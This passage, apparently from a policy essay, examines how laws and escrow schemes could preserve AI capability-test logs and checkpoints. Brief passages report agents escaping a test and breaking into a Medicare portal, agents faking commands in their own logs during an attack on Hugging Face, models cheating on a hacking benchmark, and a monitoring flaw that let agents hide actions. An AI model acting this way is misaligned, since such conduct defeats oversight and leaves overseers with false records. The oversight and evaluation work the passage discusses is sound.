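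The same logic applies to whether a company tests at all. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell show that if a company must publish whatever it learns about a product's risks, the public learns more from each test, but the company has less reason to test because it can't keep bad results to itself. This holds when the company is liable only for carelessness. It doesn't hold under strict liability, where the company pays for the harm whether or not it was careful and so gains nothing by hiding what it knew. This suggests that the temptation to keep fewer records comes largely from rules that make liability depend on fault.

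Chris Sanchirico, a law professor, observed in *Evidence Tampering* (2004) that the law polices tampering much more strictly close to a trial than at the time of the events in dispute. The 90-day example fits this pattern, since the developer can delete freely in May but risks severe sanctions for doing so a year later.

Gross argues in *A Safe Harbor from Spoliation Sanctions* that the threat of sanctions instead makes companies keep far too much, at great expense, and the drafters of the 2015 rule had the same concern. Both effects may be real, because a company that expects a particular lawsuit keeps everything that might be relevant, while one that expects none has little legal reason to keep anything. Capability tests mostly fall in the second category because they happen before the product has harmed anyone.

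It is unclear how strongly this incentive affects AI developers. They also need logs to debug harnesses and improve models, and Anthropic still had its old hacking-test runs when it looked for break-ins in July 2026. The incentive to delete is probably strongest for records with little engineering value, such as notes from staff who argued that a test was too short.

### Making it pay to keep records

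One way to discourage developers from discarding records is an adverse inference, in which the court assumes that missing records were unfavorable to the developer. In theory, if courts assume the worst about every developer that produces no logs, all developers except those with the worst logs will produce them.

The trouble is that some developers lose logs innocently. Imagine twelve developers facing lawsuits. Four have logs that would justify no damages, four have logs that would justify $50 million, and four have logs that would justify $100 million. Half of each group lose their logs by accident, and the court charges every developer without logs the average for such developers. The six unlucky ones would average $50 million. The two worst developers that still have logs now destroy them, which raises the average to

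(6 × 50 + 2 × 100) / 8 = $62.5 million.

Each of those two saves $37.5 million by destroying evidence, while two careful developers pay $62.5 million each when they should pay nothing. The 2015 committee restricted adverse inferences to intentional destruction because it wanted to avoid this second error, making careful parties pay. The solution is to make innocent loss rare. If every developer had a clear duty to keep its test logs, a missing log would be good evidence that its contents were unfavorable to the developer, and courts could draw that inference without punishing many careful companies.

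Cen and colleagues also suggest that a developer could accept an adverse inference instead of giving access to evidence it considers too sensitive to disclose. This has some appeal for a dangerous checkpoint, because the case could go ahead on the assumption that the model had the disputed ability, without anyone having to copy the weights. The plaintiff would be no worse off, but the public would never learn whether the assumption was true.

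An adverse inference doesn't penalize a developer for tests it never ran, so a developer might respond by testing less. The usual answer is to make failure to test itself a ground for liability. American courts have long expected manufacturers to know what an expert in their field would know. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a case about asbestos, a federal appeals court held that this includes a duty to test the product. The law professor Margaret Berger went further in 1997, proposing that companies that fail to research the risks of a toxic product should be liable to the people exposed, even if those people can't prove that the product can cause their illness. It is less clear what counts as adequate testing for AI. A developer could run a cursory test with weak elicitation and claim to have met its duty, and the plaintiff would need the logs to show otherwise.

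A third approach protects developers that keep good records. US law already does this in medicine and transport. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals share analyses of their own mistakes with approved safety organisations without those analyses becoming evidence in lawsuits, but the patient's original records stay available. Plaintiffs also cannot use National Transportation Safety Board accident reports in suits for damages, though they can use the facts.

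For AI, a similar rule could shield a developer's later review of its tests, and perhaps the results of re-testing an old model, while leaving the original logs, configurations and checkpoints open to discovery. The privilege would have to be defined carefully, because if it covered anything titled "safety review", developers could protect any embarrassing document by giving it that title. The rule also would not remove the incentive to delete the originals, so it would have to come with a duty to keep them.

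### Duties to delete

Some laws require companies to delete data. European data protection law lets people demand that companies erase their personal data and forbids companies to keep it longer than they need it, with an exception for data needed in legal claims. Despite the exception, conflict arose in the Times case, where American judges ordered OpenAI to keep chats from around the world. The parties later released OpenAI from having to keep the European ones.

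The conflict should be smaller for capability tests because most of the people and companies in them are invented. Agents that escape a test are the exception. The logs of the agent that broke into the Medicare portal may contain non-public data from a government system, and Australia has good reasons to want that data preserved for its investigation and then deleted.

If a developer hashes each message in a log separately, with its own nonce, and builds a Merkle tree from the hashes, it can later delete a message containing personal data and keep only that message's hash. An auditor can still check that the other messages match the sealed root and can see where the gap is. The developer should delete the nonce with the message so that nobody can confirm a guess about what the message contained.

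Orders to destroy a whole model are harder to reconcile with preservation. In 2021, the FTC made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. The Times asked in its complaint for the destruction of all GPT models trained on its articles. If a court granted that request, auditors could no longer retest any checkpoint of those models, including some that OpenAI has already retired.

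In a 2025 settlement, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated book files it had downloaded, but it did not have to destroy its models. A judge who ordered a model destroyed could let an outside custodian keep one sealed copy that could not be sold and could be used only for an investigation. The copyright owners might well object, because a copy of the model they had asked the court to destroy would still exist.

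## What frontier AI laws require developers to keep

In the 90-day example, the developer could lawfully delete its logs because no statute required it to keep them. As of December 2026, no frontier AI law in force in the United States or the European Union appears to require a developer to keep the checkpoint it tested, its harness code or its complete run logs. They mostly require documents about tests. New York passed a law that would have required more detailed records, then removed the requirement within about three months.

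California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's is SB 53, which the governor approved in September 2025. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which has an original and an amended version. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models sold in Europe, and companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show compliance. The table compares these texts. Illinois's law, two newer California laws and a federal bill rely more on auditors and are discussed below.

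| Text | Status in December 2026 | Who is covered | What they must keep, and for how long | Who may inspect it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Whatever they redact from required documents, for five years | No express right | $1 million per violation |
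| RAISE Act, as signed | Replaced | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | The safety protocol, and test records detailed enough for replication, while the model is deployed plus five years | State officials could demand the protocol; no express right to the test records | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California | No express right | $1 million, then $3 million |
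| EU AI Act | Applies, with fines possible since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the riskiest | Up-to-date technical documentation | The EU's AI Office, on request | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Companies that signed it | Documentation for ten years, incident data for at least five | The AI Office, on request | None of its own |

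### Keeping only what was redacted

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act have essentially the same retention rule. In documents the law requires them to publish, developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted information for five years. Glassman describes the California rule in *California's SB 53*.

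Under both laws, large developers have to publish only summaries of their risk assessments and results, and a system card is enough. They must explain any redactions and keep the redacted text, but neither duty covers an awkward detail that was left out of the card altogether. If Anthropic had redacted a list of crash categories from its account of the Firefox test, for example, it would have to keep that list but not the 250 run logs, which were never part of the document.

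The New York text does not specify when the five years begin, but the most natural reading is that they run from publication. OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4 was on sale for 40 months, so under this rule OpenAI could delete the redacted parts of its card 20 months after customers lost access.

Both states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. An attorney general who suspected that a card understated a model's hacking ability would want to compare it with the logs, but the developer may already have deleted the logs without breaking either law.

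Even the narrow duty to keep redacted material is weakly enforced. The amended New York text (New York State Senate, 2026) allows fines when a large developer fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own safety framework. It does not list failure to keep unredacted information, and neither does California's penalty section.

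The rule about frameworks gives outsiders an indirect way to get developers to keep more. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, and must follow it. If the framework included a promise to keep the logs of every dangerous-capability test, breaking that promise would violate the law. Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights would therefore carry much more legal force if the company put it in its framework.

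A developer could still withdraw the promise. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a company can discard a commitment simply by publishing an updated policy. New York requires the company to publish a material change and its justification within 30 days, so outsiders might learn of the change only after the company had deleted the logs.

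### The replication clause

The duty that New York dropped comes from SB 1047, a broader California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill, formally the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required a developer to keep its unredacted safety protocol for as long as the model was available, plus five years. For the same period, the developer would have had to keep information about the tests behind its risk assessment, in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz counted the chance to examine and replicate safety tests among the bill's main benefits. SB 1047 would also have required a yearly independent audit from 2026.

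California's second attempt, SB 53, started with lighter requirements than the first. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill's authors then removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, to address opponents' concerns.

The *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2025), which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, repeated the replication clause nearly word for word. It required a large developer to record, "as and when reasonably possible", information on its tests and results that "provides sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". The developer had to keep these records while the model was deployed and for five years afterwards. A developer that published its weights might have had to keep its test records indefinitely.

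Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature to change it. The amending bill, S8828, replaced the whole article. The new article has no replication clause and no general duty to keep test records. Its only retention rule is the five-year rule for redacted information.

The amendment's changes to what developers must keep are easy to miss in summaries. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists three changes: a new definition of large developers, lower penalties and a later start date. It describes the core transparency requirements as "largely intact", which is fair for what developers must publish but not for what they must keep.

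The original text may briefly have been in force. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* gives the start date as 19 March 2026, ninety days after Hochul signed it. The amendment she signed on 27 March moved the start to January 2027. If that date is right, the replication clause applied for about eight days, and only to a large developer that deployed a frontier model in that time.

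### What the clause would have preserved

The clause would have helped an auditor considerably, though less than its wording suggests. For the Firefox test, it would have required Anthropic to record the crash categories, the container, the number of attempts and the scoring rule, because nobody could repeat the test without them. But a detailed description might have been enough for some of these, so the clause did not clearly require Anthropic to keep its harness code.

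Anthropic could probably have deleted the run logs, because a third party can repeat a procedure without the record of the first attempt, and a court might well have read "test results" to mean only the scores. The clause covered only information about tests, so it did not require Anthropic to keep the weights. An outsider could have used the records to run the same test on another model, but could not have repeated it on Opus 5 after Anthropic retired that model.

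The clause also gave nobody an express right to see the test records. New York's attorney general could demand the safety protocol but would have needed some other legal power to get the test records. Still, the original law allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation of any of these duties, including the duty to keep test records.

### Laws that rely on auditors

*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) says that Illinois's SB 315 requires an annual independent audit in addition to published frameworks and incident reports. The law firm Akerman calls this combination of disclosure and audits familiar and relatively constrained. This approach also lets the state use private experts instead of hiring its own.

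An audit gives a developer a practical reason to keep records, but an annual audit can come after most of the year's logs have been deleted. If a developer deletes its logs after 90 days and the auditor arrives on 1 January, the logs of every test before early October are gone, or about three quarters of the year's tests if they are spread evenly. The auditor will treat the missing logs as a problem only if the law or the developer's framework required the developer to keep them.

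In August 2026, California's legislature passed AB 1405, which began as a plan for a state register of AI auditors, and SB 813, which began as a plan for the state to approve private organisations that would certify AI models. According to AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, Newsom signed two bills in September that create the first state framework for independent AI auditing. These are almost certainly AB 1405 and SB 813. At least in their early versions, both dealt mainly with who may check a model, not with what its developer must preserve.

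Congress has not passed an equivalent law. House members introduced H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026) describes it as a bipartisan bill that would require transparency, independent evaluation and incident reporting. On 23 November, *The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) still urged states to protect their citizens unless Congress acted.

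State duties may not last. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that the California and New York laws could be prime targets under an executive order from President Trump that tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. If a federal law replaces the state laws, any retention rule in it will matter more than New York's law.

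### Access to a model in Europe

Article 53 of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, on request. For models with systemic risk, a category that includes the most capable ones, the documentation must describe the evaluation methods and results in detail. A company can keep the documentation up to date by overwriting it, so this duty alone would not preserve earlier versions that described past tests.

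Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. It may conduct these evaluations when documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. Refusing access can lead to a fine.

The power to demand access is useful only while the model exists. Suppose a company tests a checkpoint in March 2027, releases a slightly different one in April and deletes the first in May. In December, users discover a dangerous ability, and the Commission asks for the tested checkpoint, which the company can no longer supply. Article 92 does not forbid the deletion, so the Commission would have to look for a breach of another duty. It could test the released model, but that would not show whether the March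 test had missed the ability. The FDA avoids this problem by requiring testing sites to keep reserve samples.

The Code of Practice goes further by committing its signatories to keep earlier versions of their model documentation, along with detailed descriptions of their evaluations, until ten years after the model goes on the market. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, and Meta has refused.

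The Code also comes closest to requiring run logs. A signatory's report to the AI Office must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any particular attempts that materially affect the company's understanding of a risk. If models succeeded by cheating in 4.8% of the logs, as in CAISI's internal hacking benchmark, five random logs would have about a 22% chance (1 − 0.952^5) of including such a case.

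The AI Office can ask for more samples later, and a company can provide them only if it still has the logs. This implies that signatories should keep at least some logs, but the Code does not specify how long. A company that deleted its logs after a year could argue that its ten-year duty covers descriptions of evaluations, not the raw records.

The next table applies these texts to the evidence from a capability test.

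| Evidence | RAISE Act, as signed | California and amended RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested checkpoint | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Harness code | Possibly, if nobody could repeat the test without it | Only parts redacted from a required document | A description of the evaluation |
| Settings, tasks and scoring rules | Yes, in enough detail to repeat the test | Only parts redacted from a required document | A description of the evaluation |
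| Run logs | Probably only the results | Only parts redacted from a required document | Samples, and more on request |

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to keep the systems' automatically generated logs for at least six months. These rules cover products in use and would not normally apply to a developer's hacking tests.

### LaRoche's forensic gap

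LaRoche's main complaint is that state laws, while requiring developers to report safety incidents, do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep.

The amended RAISE Act supports this criticism. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services reviews the reports and can pass them to other agencies. The Act gives the office no express power to demand run logs, order an investigation into the cause or stop a developer from deleting evidence.

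A report with those four items would have preserved very little after the attack on Hugging Face, and it would have included none of the agents' messages that OpenAI copied from its software cache.

New York's definition of an incident might not have covered the attack. The definition includes death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. The attack injured nobody. The agents that faked commands in their own logs might meet the deception test, but only if their conduct showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", which lawyers could dispute.

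OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The Code of Practice requires signatories to analyse the cause of a serious incident and keep the data they gather for at least five years. This requirement partly closes the gap LaRoche describes, but it covers data a company collects after an incident, not the logs of tests it ran months earlier.

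In the United States, a developer that has just reported a serious incident can probably foresee a lawsuit, so it would have a duty under other law to preserve evidence. But the logs of the original capability test may already be gone by then.

New York could narrow the gap without another statute. The amended Act lets the new office write rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting requirements, including for information after an incident. The Department of Financial Services already has a similar rule in its cybersecurity regulation, which requires banks and insurers to keep, for at least five years, records that would let them reconstruct important financial transactions. A developer could reasonably object that the department has no authority to restore by regulation a duty the legislature had just removed.

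### The case for lighter duties

Hochul objected that the original RAISE Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". This is a reasonable criticism of the replication clause, because a developer could not be sure in advance how much detail a court would consider sufficient. A third party might need a page of instructions to repeat a multiple-choice test, but several gigabytes of software containers to repeat a hacking test.

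But the FDA's definition of raw data is similarly open-ended, and laboratories have worked with it since 1978. Lawmakers could also have made the clause more specific by listing the configuration, task set, harness code, run logs and checkpoint hash. Instead they deleted it, which removed the vague wording but also the requirement to keep the records.

A broader argument is that governments do not yet know enough to write detailed rules. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, warn that acting too early may entrench ineffective policies and acting too late may leave the public exposed. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence first. The law trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* also presents the law as a way to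 gather evidence without halting AI development.

This is a good argument against rules that prescribe particular tests or safeguards, since a government can add those later, but it is much weaker against a rule on keeping records. If California decides in 2028 that it needs to know how well developers tested their models in 2026, no new law can recover logs that the developers have deleted. Lawmakers can also require developers to keep records without agreeing on which tests are good.

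Compliance costs may favour large companies. AI Central argues that audits and similar duties require legal and compliance staff, which frontier companies can afford more easily than smaller developers that publish their weights. The states' $500 million revenue threshold exempts smaller developers from the heaviest duties, and keeping files is cheaper than hiring auditors. At one cent per gigabyte per month, five years of storage would cost $2.40 for the four gigabytes of logs from 400 long hacking attempts and $1,200 for a two-terabyte checkpoint. Staff time, security and a working copy of the old software would cost much more, but a large developer could afford them.

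The risk of theft is a stronger objection, but it applies only to keeping checkpoints. A legislature could reasonably require developers to keep logs, code and settings, and set separate rules for weights. It could let developers store one encrypted copy of each tested checkpoint on their own premises, with its hash on record, and require disclosure only under a specific order. This would burden developers less than the public reporting that SB 53 already requires, although someone would still need to check that the copy existed.

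## Ways to hold a model and its records in escrow

A developer that wanted to preserve its tested models without waiting for a law would first have to decide who holds them. It could keep everything and publish hashes, keep everything under an outside auditor's seal, or give a copy to an independent custodian or a government body. Logs, settings and harness code are fairly easy to place because a leak would do limited harm. Weights are harder to place, so the table covers them.

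| Arrangement | Who can delete the copy | Who can open and run it | Who gains a chance to steal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps it and publishes hashes | The developer, though regular storage checks would expose the loss | The developer | Nobody |
| Developer keeps it under an auditor's seal | The developer, but the auditor would notice at the next inspection | The developer and the auditor together | Nobody, if the auditor has only part of the key |
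| Independent custodian holds it | The custodian | Whoever has the key, given enough GPUs | The custodian's staff and anyone who breaks in |
| Government body holds it | The government | The government, if it has the key | Officials, contractors and the foreign spies who target them |

Each arrangement has its own weakness. A developer that publishes hashes can still refuse to open the files, and an auditor's seal does not help much if the developer closes and its creditors sell the servers. An independent custodian can keep holding the files after the developer goes bankrupt, but the custodian may go bankrupt too.

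A government can compel cooperation and already runs secure buildings, but it may want to use a model that writes exploits. It may also be the developer's opponent in court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. A company would be reluctant to deposit its models with a state that was suing it, and a court might doubt evidence that the plaintiff had stored.

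### Sealing a checkpoint with a divided key

A developer can copy a file before sealing it, so a seal can't guarantee that the sealed copy is the only one. The auditor can only make sure that one unaltered copy survives and that nobody opens that copy alone. To make this possible, the developer encrypts the copy, publishes the hash of the encrypted file and divides the key among several holders.

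In 1979, Adi Shamir published the standard method for dividing a key. If the key is 42 and any two of three holders should be able to rebuild it, the developer picks a random number, say 15, and computes 42 + 15x for x = 1, 2 and 3. The holders receive 57, 72 and 87. Holders 1 and 3 can see that their values differ by 30 over two steps, or 15 per step, and work back to 42 at x = 0. Holder 1 alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through 57 at x = 1 could have any value at x = 0. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that keeps only remainders, but the principle is the same.

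The developer, the auditor and a notary could each hold one of the three parts of the key. The developer and the auditor can then open the file together, and the auditor and the notary can open it if the developer refuses. In case of a refusal, someone other than the developer also needs a copy of the encrypted file, which a thief could not read without two parts of the key.

Dividing the key guards against both theft and loss. If a thief has a 5% chance of getting each part, the chance of getting at least two of the three is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. If each holder has a 10% chance of losing its part, the chance that at least two parts are lost is 2.8%. Both figures assume that thefts or losses are independent, but three holders that use the same key-storage product could all lose their parts to one flaw.

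The protection also ends when somebody uses the key. A model must be in a computer's memory to run, so whoever controls that computer could copy it during a re-test. The safest place for the re-test is therefore probably the developer's own premises, where staff already have access to the weights.

### What software escrow has worked out

Companies have used escrow for source code for decades. For example, a bank that depends on a small supplier's program may worry that the supplier will go bankrupt and leave nobody able to fix it. The supplier therefore deposits the source code with an escrow agent under a three-party contract that lists the events that trigger its release, typically including bankruptcy and failure to maintain the program. When the bank asks for the code, the agent usually notifies the supplier, which has a short time to object, and an arbitrator settles any dispute.

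Checks on the deposit carry over well. An escrow agent may offer to confirm that the listed files are present, or go further and build a working program from them, because a deposit can turn out to be incomplete when the customer needs it. For a model, the equivalent checks would run in this order:

1. Confirm that the checkpoint's hash matches the one in the run logs.
2. Load the model with the deposited tokenizer, prompt format and serving program.
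3. Compare its answers with those an evaluator saved during the original test.
4. Repeat a few tasks that the model passed.

The release conditions need more rewriting. A bank that receives escrowed source code can use it as it likes, but an auditor should be allowed only to answer a particular question. The contract could allow a re-test when a regulator or court orders one, when the developer wants to delete the deposit, or when two named evaluators confirm that a product has done something that, according to its system card, it could not do. Parties could argue for months over whether a vaguer trigger, such as "serious harm", had been met.

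The contract should also settle how much access a release gives. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tests how audits improve with more access to a model, more queries and more computing power. In one experiment, an auditor had to tell whether a developer had reported a model's real answer or its answer to a different input. Access to the model's internal layers was decisive, which suggests that a developer could easily fool an auditor who receives only typed answers from a re-test. That experiment used small classifiers, so the result may not hold for a frontier model. In another experiment, on detecting lies by four large language models, more access did not always help with kinds of lie that the auditor had not trained on. Depending on the question, a developer that refuses to release its weights might therefore offer extra queries or computing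 time instead.

If a developer goes bankrupt, US law protects a software customer's rights under an escrow contract, but it might not protect an auditor's, because an auditor does not license the software. The weights would also be among the developer's most valuable assets, and a buyer could want every other copy destroyed, so the contract should require the escrow copy to be kept after a sale.

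### Two proposals from 2026

A proposal posted online in 2026 combines several techniques from earlier sections. The name of the released model would include a hash of it, so that the developer could not silently swap in a different model without changing the name. The developer would record the system card tests inside a hardware enclave, with complete transcripts. It would also put an identical copy of the model in escrow and commit to a schedule for publishing it, such as releasing it once publicly available models surpass it on every risk the developer tracks.

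Abraham and Bucknall found that customers of nine providers could not trace an answer to the matching evaluation, and the hash in the name would largely fix this. The scheduled release is less useful for investigating an incident. If a dangerous ability surfaces five months after a model is deployed, few people would want the weights published then, and the model may not meet the release condition for years. The condition is also hard to judge, because a model can trail public ones on every benchmark and still have an ability that nobody has measured. A mistaken publication could not be undone. It would be safer for the schedule to trigger a supervised re-test and for publication to need a separate decision.

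The other proposal, called proof of retention, leaves the model with the developer. The developer registers a fingerprint of the file when it archives the model and regularly posts a short proof that it still has the file, using the proofs of retrievability described earlier. The proposal's cost estimate is a few hundred dollars a year, or about $10,000 over thirty years with backup copies. This is plausible, since a single two-terabyte copy costs $7,200 over thirty years at the storage price assumed earlier, one cent per gigabyte per month.

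Its proponent calls the method strictly safer than escrow because it creates no new copies. That is true of theft, but unlike escrow, proof of retention does not protect against a developer that refuses to open the file or goes out of business. The proponent also acknowledges that a lab could register a worthless file, so an outside auditor would have to certify the original. A developer that encrypts the model and loses the key can keep passing the storage checks with a file that nobody can read, so an auditor should occasionally watch the developer decrypt the file and run the model.

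### How much escrow adds to the risk of theft

In a 2024 report, RAND, an American research institute, listed 38 ways to attack model weights. It advised developers to keep all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems and to cut the number of people with access. Giving a copy to a custodian adds another system to protect and more people with access. If the developer and the custodian each have a 2% chance per year of having the model stolen, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is almost 4%. If the custodian's chance is 10%, the total is nearly 12%. A small escrow company would struggle to match a frontier developer's security, and RAND did not think developers could yet stop the most capable states.

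Cryptographers debated a similar problem in the 1990s, when the US government wanted third parties to hold copies of people's encryption keys so that the police could read messages. Eleven cryptographers and security researchers, including Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, argued in a 1997 paper that any such system would create new ways to reach the protected data, tempt insiders to misuse their access, and make the key holders valuable targets. They also argued that nobody knew how to run one securely at the required scale.

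Model escrow avoids part of this critique. An auditor needs access to perhaps a few dozen files, and that access can be slow and open, unlike the quick and secret access to millions of keys that the police wanted. A custodian can therefore keep the files offline and have several people attend every opening. But the point about targets applies more strongly to model escrow, because a custodian with the weights of every frontier model would be one of the most attractive targets in the world, while a stolen encryption key exposes only one person's messages. Depositing each company's models in a different place would limit the damage from a single theft.

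*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) identifies seven risks of letting outsiders evaluate a model, including theft, accidental exposure, stolen passwords, tampering with the model, and access that outlasts the evaluation. That last risk is easy to overlook in escrow because the deposit may last for years while the people responsible for it change jobs. Each release from escrow should therefore create new credentials that expire after the re-test. The project, which Google supported, covered evaluation companies and independent researchers but not government regulators, so it does not show how safely a government body could hold a model.

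A reasonable compromise is to give outsiders everything except usable weights. The evaluator or custodian would hold the logs, settings, harness, a set of saved answers and perhaps the encrypted checkpoint, and the developer would run the model under supervision. Logs from hacking tests can contain working exploits, so whoever holds them would still need decent security.

### The cost of keeping a model usable

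Storage is the smallest part of the bill, because the yearly restarts suggested earlier need GPUs and engineers.

Suppose a developer restarts a two-terabyte model once a year for two days on 32 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that costs about $4,600. If an engineer who costs $300,000 a year spends two weeks fixing whatever has broken, that adds about $11,500. The total is roughly $16,000 a year, or 67 times the $240 it costs to store one copy. These are rough assumptions, but the engineer's time would probably still be the larger cost even if the assumed GPU price were quite wrong. The cost would rise as the old chips disappear.

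Re-testing costs even more. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* (Chen, Rabanser and colleagues) reports that evaluating several agents on ExploitBench, the browser-attack test described earlier, cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits, excluding the engineering work to set up and maintain the test. Reviewing the results takes further work, because agents produce far more text than people can inspect.

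The developer should probably pay for upkeep, since it chose how complicated to make the system. If it also pays for each re-test, it has a reason to resist re-tests, but if the person asking pays, only governments and rich plaintiffs can afford to ask. A fee charged at release and put into a fund for later re-tests would avoid both problems. For a company that trains frontier models, $16,000 a year per tested checkpoint is very little.

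### Where escrow fits among audits

Brundage and colleagues grade audits of frontier developers by four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4). At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, the auditor assumes less and examines the whole organisation, and at AAL-4 it can rule out materially significant deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, the best current practice, as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible for now.

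Published hashes would add little to an AAL-1 audit unless the developer agreed to open the files. A copy that the developer cannot delete gives the auditor one less thing to take on trust, which suits the aims of AAL-2. Even perfect escrow would not meet AAL-4, because a developer can leave a run out of the deposit.

Escrow would also help with their recommendation that each audit finding state its assumptions and lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. If the audit report includes the hash of the tested checkpoint and the date of the settings, anyone inside the company can see when a change has made the finding out of date.

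### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like that of employees. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), these evaluators, unlike those who test a model through an API, can examine monitoring systems, training environments and internal documents, question staff, and follow up unexpected findings. Nuclear power stations and banks already have similar inspections.

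Early trials show why this access matters. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several unknown vulnerabilities. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a similar exercise at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. Testing an escrowed model would not have revealed that flaw, because it was in the software around the model.

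Embedded evaluators can also see models that never reach customers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. An escrow rule that covers only released models has the same gap, since most of the agents in that attack ran on an internal model.

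OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to a company statement quoted by ITPro, each assessor can see some of the material OpenAI's own researchers use, such as checkpoints, source code and the data from training and tests. This is close to what an auditor would want, but a few months of access does not ensure that the material is preserved afterwards.

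The terms also leave OpenAI a good deal of control. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that the company can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and can choose which staff Apollo speaks to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Mowshowitz, who welcomed the agreements, also concluded in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that they fall short of the promised employee-level access.

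Preserved records are especially valuable to Apollo because of one of its terms. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo explaining that it cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a test ran with a broken tool, and OpenAI declines to confirm it. Apollo can still publish the claim if the test log supports it, but without the log it can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

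Evaluators may also lose their own evidence. CNA reports that in the summer pilot, the researchers worked on devices that OpenAI supplied and that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. Apollo's team of six will work at OpenAI for four months. If an ability surfaces after that, the team may no longer be able to open the relevant logs.

As an easy partial remedy, the evaluators could end each day by hashing the logs and checkpoints they had examined, with a nonce where needed, and taking the hashes home. A year later, they could confirm that the files shown to an investigator were the ones they had seen.

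Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also suggests a way to choose what to keep. It proposes building each assessment around specific safety claims by the developer, which evaluators try to verify or disprove. For a claim such as "this model cannot write a working browser exploit", the developer would preserve the supporting checkpoint, logs and settings for as long as it relied on the claim. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from evaluators and researchers, lists five conditions, including access equal to that of highly privileged staff and protection from retaliation. None concerns how long a developer must keep its evidence.

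Embedded evaluators and preserved checkpoints complement each other. Embedded evaluators can notice an unregistered test, a missing log or a team that ignores its own alerts while there is still time to fix the problem, but they can look only for what people know to look for at the time. A preserved checkpoint lets someone later investigate a question that nobody thought of during the test.

### An ability that surfaces after five months

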